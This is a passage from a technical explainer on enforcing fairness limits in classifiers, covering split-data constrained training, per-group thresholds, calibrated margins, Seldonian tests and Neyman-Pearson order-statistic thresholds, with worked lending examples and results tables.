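Cotter and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their definitions. Their equal opportunity example divides by the share of all examples that are in the group and have positive labels, which is smaller still. If a quarter of the 5% group have positive labels, the range is 80.

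Another of their examples avoids the division by drawing from each set separately and combining the draws into tuples. This keeps the range at 1 for a limit on one group's rate, but the smallest set then determines n. Using separate data removes the model's complexity from the bound but doesn't reduce sampling error. A 5% group has 250 members among 5,000 examples, and the bound for a ceiling on its rate is 28 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 50,000 members, or a million examples in all.

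### The algorithms in the experiments have no proofs

The grid version needs an ideal optimiser. A second version uses gradient descent, but it trains a model from scratch in every round, and its proof requires the loss and the hinge constraints to be strongly convex. The experiments instead use two faster algorithms that update the model and the weights together. The model then depends on the whole history of the weights, not just their latest values, so the argument from a fixed list no longer applies, and more information about the constraint half can leak into the model.

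One of the two algorithms is 0-1 swap with a batch from each half, as described above. The other uses ordinary multipliers, as 0-1 ext does. For both, Cotter and colleagues saved 100 models from each run and used the linear program to build a reduced mixture, measuring losses on the model half and violations on the constraint half. In the baseline, the same algorithms used both halves together for both purposes, so the two approaches had the same total amount of data.

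The first experiment used simulated data designed to encourage overfitting. The data were 1,000 points drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and the task was to tell which cloud a point came from while keeping recall at 97% or more. Each point had 1,000 features, which measured how close it was to each of 1,000 reference points. A parameter σ controlled how fast the feature values fell with distance. As σ approaches zero, even a linear classifier behaves like a rule that copies the label of the nearest reference point, which overfits badly.

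Cotter and colleagues trained a linear model and networks with 5, 10 and 100 hidden units on ten random splits of the data into equal thirds. The two-dataset approach consistently came closer to the recall limit on test data, but was slightly less accurate. It helped most with 100 hidden units and least with the linear model, as expected if it works by stopping the model from fitting the constraint to particular examples.

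### Four real datasets

The second experiment's results are averages over 100 random splits of each training set into halves. Cotter and colleagues wanted the networks to overfit, so they used 50 hidden units, more than the tasks needed.

| Dataset | Model | Training / test examples | Limits | Unconstrained test error | Unconstrained test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 1,459 / 499 | False positive rate of eight groups of communities no higher than the overall rate | 14.2% | 30.0 points |
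| Business Entity Resolution | Lattice | 11,560 / 3,856 | 19 limits on recall and accuracy | 15.6% | 27.8 points |
| Adult | Neural network | 32,561 / 16,281 | Positive rate of women, men, Black people and white people at least 80% of the overall rate | 15.6% | 7.5 points |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 4,110 / 2,026 | Among reoffenders, positive rate of the same four groups at most 5 points above the overall rate | 35.3% | 4.6 points |

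In Communities and Crime, the task is to predict whether a community has a high crime rate, and the groups are communities with a high or low percentage of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white residents. The next table gives the test results with constraints. Errors are in per cent and violations are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Multipliers | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets |
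|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0-1 swap | 17.3 | 19.9 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| | Ordinary | 18.1 | 19.5 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0-1 swap | 22.2 | 22.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| | Ordinary | 23.2 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Adult | 0-1 swap | 15.6 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| | Ordinary | 15.6 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS | 0-1 swap | 35.3 | 37.8 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| | Ordinary | 34.9 | 37.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

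Separate data lowered the average violation in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.1 points on Business Entity Resolution. On that dataset, 0-1 swap violated the limits by 4.0 points even on the constraint half, so overfitting was only part of the problem. With ordinary multipliers, the 0.1-point reduction came with a 3.5-point rise in error. On the other three datasets, the violation fell by 0.5 to 3.4 points and the error rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

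COMPAS shows most clearly why separate data can help. The unconstrained network's error was 21.6% on the training data and 35.3% on the test set. It violated the limit by only 0.4 points in training, but by 4.6 points on the test set. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct in training, and adding it with a single dataset lowered the test violation only to 3.8 points. Setting the multipliers on the constraint half, which the network had not memorised, lowered it to 0.4 points.

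Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from fitting the model on half as many examples, and the study does not separate this from the loss caused by meeting the limits more closely. It also does not test whether training on all the data under a slightly stricter limit would have done as well. The average violations don't show how often the limits held, and they are below zero only on Communities and Crime. Even those figures imply some slack that the published description omits. A high group and its matching low group together cover every community, so without slack at least one of the two must have a violation of zero or more.

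### Training freely, then setting a threshold per group

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed keeping the trained model and changing only the threshold on its scores. Suppose the bank wants to approve 36% of each group. It scores a fresh sample of 600 people from A and 400 from B, then sets each group's threshold to approve the 216 highest scorers in A and the 144 highest in B. The sample doesn't need labels when the goal is parity.

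The bank fits only one number per group, so it has little room to overfit. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in a group's measured rate at every possible threshold at once. For five groups of 250 members and 95% confidence, the bound is 10 percentage points, compared with 28 for a 250-member group in the two-dataset calculation. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, gives another reason to use held-out data. Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees with default settings can reach zero training error on standard datasets. When they do, Fairlearn's reduction method fails to enforce fairness in error rates across groups.

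Some limits need more than one threshold per group. Equalised odds requires true and false positive rates to match across groups, and a single cutoff in each group usually can't achieve both. Hardt and colleagues then use two cutoffs in a group, approving everyone above the higher one and deciding at random for people between them. Thresholds are also harder to set when groups overlap. To limit the rates of women, men, Black people and white people separately, a practitioner needs a threshold for each combination, such as Black women, and each combination contains fewer people as more attributes are added. Constrained training handles overlapping groups without a separate threshold for each combination.

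Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to show that different limits reduce a lender's profit by very different amounts. They assumed that the lender profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%.

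### When thresholds are enough

Thresholds add no loss if the scores are the true probabilities of a positive label given everything known about a person, including their group. Hardt and colleagues proved that some rule using only the score and the group then does as well as any classifier that meets the limit. For imperfect scores and a limit on equalised odds or equal opportunity, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest gap between the distributions of the imperfect scores and the true probabilities within any combination of group and label. A gap of 0.02 could add up to 0.057 to the loss.

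*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the corrected classifier is no better than guessing. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, group membership predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and one other feature does so 90% of the time, independently of group given whether the applicant would repay. A classifier trained only to minimise errors uses group membership and ignores the other feature. Any correction based on its decisions must then treat everyone alike to satisfy equalised odds, which gives an error of 50%. Using the other feature alone would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%.

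In this example, the correction works if it uses proper probability scores. The true probability of repayment is 0.99 or 0.68 in the group that usually repays, depending on the other feature, and 0.32 or 0.01 in the other group. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second recover the 10% rule exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the correction can fail even with scores if the model is too restricted, for example to only a few features.

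They therefore combine the two approaches by training under an approximate limit on half the data, then fitting four approval probabilities on the other half, one for each combination of group and original decision. The guarantee on the final violation does not depend on the model's complexity, but it weakens as the rarest combination of group and label gets rarer. The first step is computationally intractable for almost any useful class of models because it minimises exact errors. Cotter and colleagues borrowed the idea of splitting the data from this procedure and extended it to limits that no simple correction can enforce.

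*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports a recent, less encouraging test of such combinations. On two tabular datasets, applying a correction after constrained training generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

### Eleven thousand models

The largest comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), favours thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models across 11 evaluation tasks to compare ordinary classifiers with five fairness methods, including both versions of the reduction to weighted classification and FairGBM, a constrained form of boosting. The limit was equalised odds with varying amounts of slack.

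Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholds because researchers often held thresholds to exact equality while allowing other methods some slack, and because they compared methods built on models of different quality. To correct for the second problem, they took every trained model, fair or not, and reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone. They then picked the model with the highest validation accuracy, set its thresholds on the validation data for each level of slack, and measured the results on test data. With these thresholds, that one model matched or beat every other method at every level of violation, within the 95% confidence intervals. One version of the reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

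Fairness methods still produced the chosen model on three of the five main census tasks. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to better scores, not to the constraint itself. They tested tabular data, where boosted trees probably give nearly ideal scores, but not images or text. Even the smallest dataset had roughly 10,000 validation examples, so the study did not test thresholds set on a few hundred people. It also did not test the two-dataset method.

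*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) also supports setting multipliers on separate data, with a guarantee for models that predict a number. It requires the same share of each group's predictions to fall below chosen cutoffs. The method fits the model on labelled data, then sets multipliers on N separate unlabelled examples, rounding predictions to K possible values. The expected violation is at most a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N, whatever the original model. The constant depends on the size of the smallest group. The second term can be large. The paper's experiment on crime data used about 400 unlabelled examples, and with the default of 201 values K²/N is about 100, so the bound is too large to be informative there.

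### When the classifier cannot use a person's group

A classifier can't apply a separate threshold to each group if nobody records the group at decision time, or if the law forbids using it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The bank in the running example would face a similar restriction, since US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. Charpentier and colleagues warn that regulation or institutional policy may also restrict collecting and using group data to set the thresholds.

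The two-dataset method needs group labels in both halves of the training data but not for new applicants, because the finished model doesn't have to use group as an input. This is its main practical advantage over thresholds. It cannot always match their accuracy, since a model without group as an input has less information.

If the training data lack group labels too, the options are weaker. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) constrained the rates of stand-in groups and found that this can also improve fairness for the real ones, though how well it works probably depends on the stand-ins. *CAFP (2026)* takes a model that uses the protected attribute, runs it once with each value of the attribute and averages the two predictions. The result no longer depends on a person's recorded group, but other features may still reveal it, so averaging does not hold any group's positive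 rate to a set limit. *OxonFair* builds on a method that infers each person's group, sets thresholds for the inferred groups and compresses the result into a single network. The network doesn't need a recorded group at decision time, but it may still treat people differently by inferred group, which could raise the same legal objection as explicit thresholds.

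## Tightened limits and tests before use

Even with multipliers set on separate data, training tends to stop right at the limit, so the true rate violates it about half the time. To make violations less likely, a practitioner has to train to a stricter limit, with a margin that depends on the group's size and the acceptable risk of failure.

### How large the margin must be

Suppose a group's positive rate may not exceed 30%, and a practitioner checks a finished classifier on 400 validation examples from the group. If the true rate is exactly 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.29 percentage points. The measured rate then has only a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard errors, or 3.8 points, below the true rate. With this one-sided 95% margin, the practitioner should accept the classifier only if its measured rate is at most 26.2%.

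If five groups each have their own cap and a 5% risk, the total risk can reach 25%. Allowing each group a 1% risk keeps the total at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap. At 99% confidence the margin is 2.326 standard errors, or 5.3 points, so each group's measured rate may be at most 24.7%.

An exact binomial count gives nearly the same answers, and it also works for small groups. For a 30% cap, it allows these measured rates:

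| Group members checked | Highest rate allowed, 95% confidence | Highest rate allowed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 22% | 19% |
| 400 | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 1,000 | 27.5% | 26.6% |
| 10,000 | 29.2% | 28.9% |

Extra confidence is easier to get than extra precision. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence slightly less than doubles the margin, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many people. Charpentier and colleagues prove a similar result for their fair regression method: the margin grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

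The margin covers chance differences between the sample and the population, provided that nobody used the sample to choose or adjust the classifier. It does not cover changes in the population or errors in the records of who belongs to the group. It also assumes independent examples, so 400 applicants from a few households or branches may need a larger margin. The margin applies to the population's positive rate, and keeping the rate among the next 400 applicants under 30% with 95% confidence requires a larger margin of 5.3 points, because both samples vary by chance.

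Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, compared measured gaps between groups directly with their targets, without a margin. The selected models, which also had to protect individual privacy, met the target on three of five datasets. On two of those three, the measured gap equalled the target to two decimal places, so the gap on a new sample could easily exceed the target.

How much a margin reduces accuracy depends on who loses a positive decision. Refusing an applicant who would repay with probability q adds 2q − 1 expected mistakes, which is zero when q is one half. If the cap already forces the bank to refuse people with an 80% chance of repaying, each further refusal adds 0.6 expected mistakes. Lowering the group's positive rate from 30% to 26.2% would then raise its error rate by 2.3 percentage points.

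### Building the margin into training

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, add the margin to the constraint itself. They prove that ordinary constrained training breaks a binding limit (one that costs accuracy to meet) with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows. Their constraint is approximately:

> measured violation + z × σ(θ) / √n ≤ 0

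Here σ(θ) is the estimated standard deviation of the violation from one example to the next, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The margin changes with the model because σ does. For a 30% cap and 400 group members, the measured rate can be as high as 26.4%. This is slightly higher than in the first calculation because σ is smaller at a rate of 26% than at 30%. A margin that protected every possible model at once would be much larger.

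This formula is hard to train with because it can be non-convex even when the original constraint is convex. Xue and colleagues therefore use a nearly equivalent requirement, that the model meet the original limit under every reweighting of the training examples whose χ² divergence from equal weights is at most z²/n. In the example, the worst permitted reweighting puts enough extra weight on the positive decisions to raise 26.4% to 30%. The new requirement adds only two numbers per constraint to the optimisation. For rates, Xue and colleagues take gradients from a surrogate and update the multipliers with exact counts, as the 0-1 method does.

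They tested this on the Adult dataset using a logistic classifier, with limits of 1 to 5 percentage points on the gap between men's and women's positive rates. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they could calculate each model's true gap, and drew 100 training samples, each half its size. Ordinary training met the limit in about half of the runs. The calibrated versions met it at close to the requested frequencies of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. With 100 runs, a frequency near 95% is uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

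Xue and colleagues report a "2% increase in error rate", apparently about 2 percentage points, when going from ordinary training to 95%. The margin alone should add less than that, because with roughly 24,000 training examples it is only about 1 point of the gap, and lowering the men's rate by 1 point changes fewer than 1% of all decisions. If the figure is in percentage points, much of the increase probably comes from the surrogate or the optimiser.

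In the same experiments, the two-dataset method met the limit only slightly more often than ordinary training, and its error rate varied more. This is expected of a method that measures the violation on fresh data but leaves no margin.

With several limits, the chance of meeting all of them depends on how they are correlated. If two independent limits each hold 95% of the time, both hold about 90% of the time, and a positive correlation raises that figure. To avoid unnecessary margins, Xue and colleagues suggest training once without margins and then tightening only the limits that were binding.

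The theory requires a large sample, smooth functions and a single best model. Exact rates are not smooth, and a neural network rarely has a single best setting of its parameters. More seriously, the method measures violations on the training examples, so a network that has memorised exceptions for 87 people in group B could memorise a few more to satisfy the margin. The method therefore suits simple models with plenty of data.

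### Testing a finished model

*Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, test the model on data that played no part in training. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), require an algorithm a, given random data D, to satisfy:

> Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g is the true violation of the model that the algorithm returns. The algorithm works as follows:

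1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The size of the margin depends on the bound. For the 30% cap and 400 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 6.1 points, so the measured rate may be at most 23.9%. Student's t-test requires only about 3.8 points, but it relies on an approximation, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". For a cap on a single rate, the exact binomial test gives a strict guarantee and still allows a measured rate of up to 26.0%.

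The guarantee holds for any kind of model, including a network that has memorised its training data. It caps the chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit, and "no solution found" counts as a success, so fewer than 95% of the models actually released may comply. For example, if every candidate had a true rate of 31%, about 2% of them would pass the test, and all of those would break the limit.

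A candidate also needs a true rate some margin below the limit to pass reliably. One with a true rate of 26% passes the exact test only about half the time, and passing nine times in ten requires a true rate of about 23.5%. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) points out that the search for a candidate can overfit its own data and so overestimate the chance of passing. It therefore doubles the width of the confidence interval during the search, which in the example means aiming for a rate of about 22.5%.

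Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict whether students would have a grade average above 3.0. They ran 250 trials for each of five fairness definitions, including parity, with δ at 5%. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, while the two comparison methods, Fairlearn and the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, each failed on at least one. The Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy but returned no solution when there was too little training data.

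UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page gives two reasons for that answer. Either the limits are impossible to meet, or the user has asked for high confidence with too little data. More data solves only the second problem. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves that, for a related algorithm, the probability of finding a solution approaches one as the amount of data grows, if a suitable model exists.

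In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of test from classifiers to data representations. They convert people's records into new features that other organisations can use for their own predictions. The guarantee is meant to cover every classifier built on those features. To test it, they train an adversary to guess each person's group from the features, then use held-out data to bound the gap between groups in the adversary's positive rates. On three datasets, their method kept the gap within the limit at the desired rate. Six earlier methods either broke the limit with a probability of at least 10% or predicted less accurately. The proof assumes the strongest possible adversary, which training can only approximate.

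### Choosing a threshold by counting

Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the false positive rate, can set a threshold rather than only accept or reject a model. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) apply a trained scoring function to n held-out negative examples and sort the scores from low to high. The classifier marks an example positive if its score is above the k-th lowest of these scores, called the k-th order statistic.

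For a limit α, the false positive rate is too high only if the k-th score lies below the point that separates the lowest 1 − α of all negative scores from the rest. Each held-out score falls below that point with probability 1 − α. The chance that at least k of them do, and hence that the limit fails, is at most:

> v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ

The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. The strictest available choice is the highest score, k = n, which fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With a 5% limit, this probability is 5.1% for 58 examples and 4.85% for 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 held-out negatives.

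The method also works for a cap on a group's positive rate if a random sample of the whole group, which needs no labels, replaces the negatives. A 30% cap at 95% confidence requires at least nine people, since 0.7⁹ is 4.0%, below the allowed 5%. With only nine, the threshold is their highest score, and the classifier will approve 10% of the group on average. With 400 people, the threshold is the 296th-lowest score, which leaves 104 people (26.0%) above it.

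The exact test also allowed 104 positives, but only for a classifier fixed in advance. Here the same 400 people determine the threshold, and no larger margin is needed. The method also uses more of the permitted rate. Its actual positive rate averages 26.2%, whereas a model needs an actual rate of about 23.5% to pass the test nine times in ten.

Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with a 5% limit on the false positive rate. When they set the threshold so that the measured rate just met the limit, only about half of the classifiers had an actual rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. When they used order statistics to choose the threshold, at least 95% of the classifiers met the limit.

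A classifier that cannot use a person's group can still satisfy all the caps by applying the highest of the groups' thresholds to everyone. With five groups, each threshold should be set at 99% confidence. Some groups may end up far below their caps, and the method does not extend to parity.

*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the algorithm to data in multidimensional arrays, with a default limit of 10% and a 10% risk of exceeding it. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) extends the algorithm to control the false positive rate and equal opportunity together.

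### Which method fits which problem

| Method | Guarantee | Data needed | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated constraint | The limit holds with about the chosen probability, for smooth problems and large samples | None set aside | The margin |
| Seldonian test | The chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, for any model | A separate test sample with enough members of each group | The margin, extra room to pass the test and less training data; there may be no model at all |
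| Order-statistic threshold | The chance of breaking the cap is at most δ, for any scoring function | A separate sample of each group, above a minimum size | The margin and less training data |

For a cap on one group's positive rate, the order-statistic threshold is the best choice if the classifier can use a separate threshold. It gives a strict guarantee and always returns a classifier once the sample reaches the minimum size. A Seldonian test is more flexible for parity or overlapping groups. A calibrated constraint is a good first stage for either method, because a model trained with a margin is more likely to pass a later test.

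Recent theory also provides bounds that need no separate pass-or-fail test. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) reports its bounds on error and unfairness alongside average test results from five runs. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that, with high probability, a model's true violation exceeds its measured one by no more than a stated amount. Neither result shows how often a trained classifier would meet a given limit on new data. Xue and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues measure this with repeated-sample experiments, which other studies could easily copy.

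### When the group is too small

A simple cap remains attainable for small groups after a margin is added, despite a common objection, because a classifier can always approve fewer people. But the margin can be large. With 50 members to check, a 30% cap becomes an 18% cap in practice, which may harm the group the limit was meant to protect.

The objection is correct for parity. Suppose the bank tests a classifier on 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, with approval rates near 36% and 2 points of slack. The 95% margin is about 3.1 points for B and 2.0 points for A. To pass, B's measured rate would have to be at least 1.1 points above the overall rate, and A's would have to be no lower than the overall rate. No classifier can meet both conditions, because the overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates. Even a classifier with exactly equal measured rates would need about 2,300 test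 applicants to pass.

Tong and colleagues had a similar problem with data on mass killings by governments, where only 60 of 6,365 records preceded one. If 30 of these are held out, the lowest limit on the share of events missed that order statistics can support at 90% confidence is 7.4%. They suggested a limit of 20% to keep the false alarm rate at or below 40%.

Even without the margin, the sample would still be too small to show that the limit holds. The bank can collect more records, widen the slack, or accept a lower confidence. At 80% confidence, the margin for 400 people and a 30% cap is 1.9 points instead of 3.8. Whoever sets the limit should make that choice openly, since it determines how often a mistake harms the group.

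### When a model fails and the developer tries again

Repeated testing on the same data weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests ten models in turn, each with a true rate just above 30%. If the results are independent and each model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The developer can prevent this by setting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the risk among them. Ten attempts at 0.5% each keep the total risk at 5%. For 400 test examples and a 30% cap, this raises the margin from 3.8 to 5.9 points, so each model's measured rate must be at most 24.1%.

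This correction works even if the developer designs each model after the last one fails, as long as the only feedback is that it failed. The developer's next step then depends only on the training data, so the test data cannot influence the list of candidates. If the developer also sees the measured rates, later models can overfit to the people in the test set, and dividing the risk by ten is no longer enough. It is then safest to test the next model on a fresh sample.
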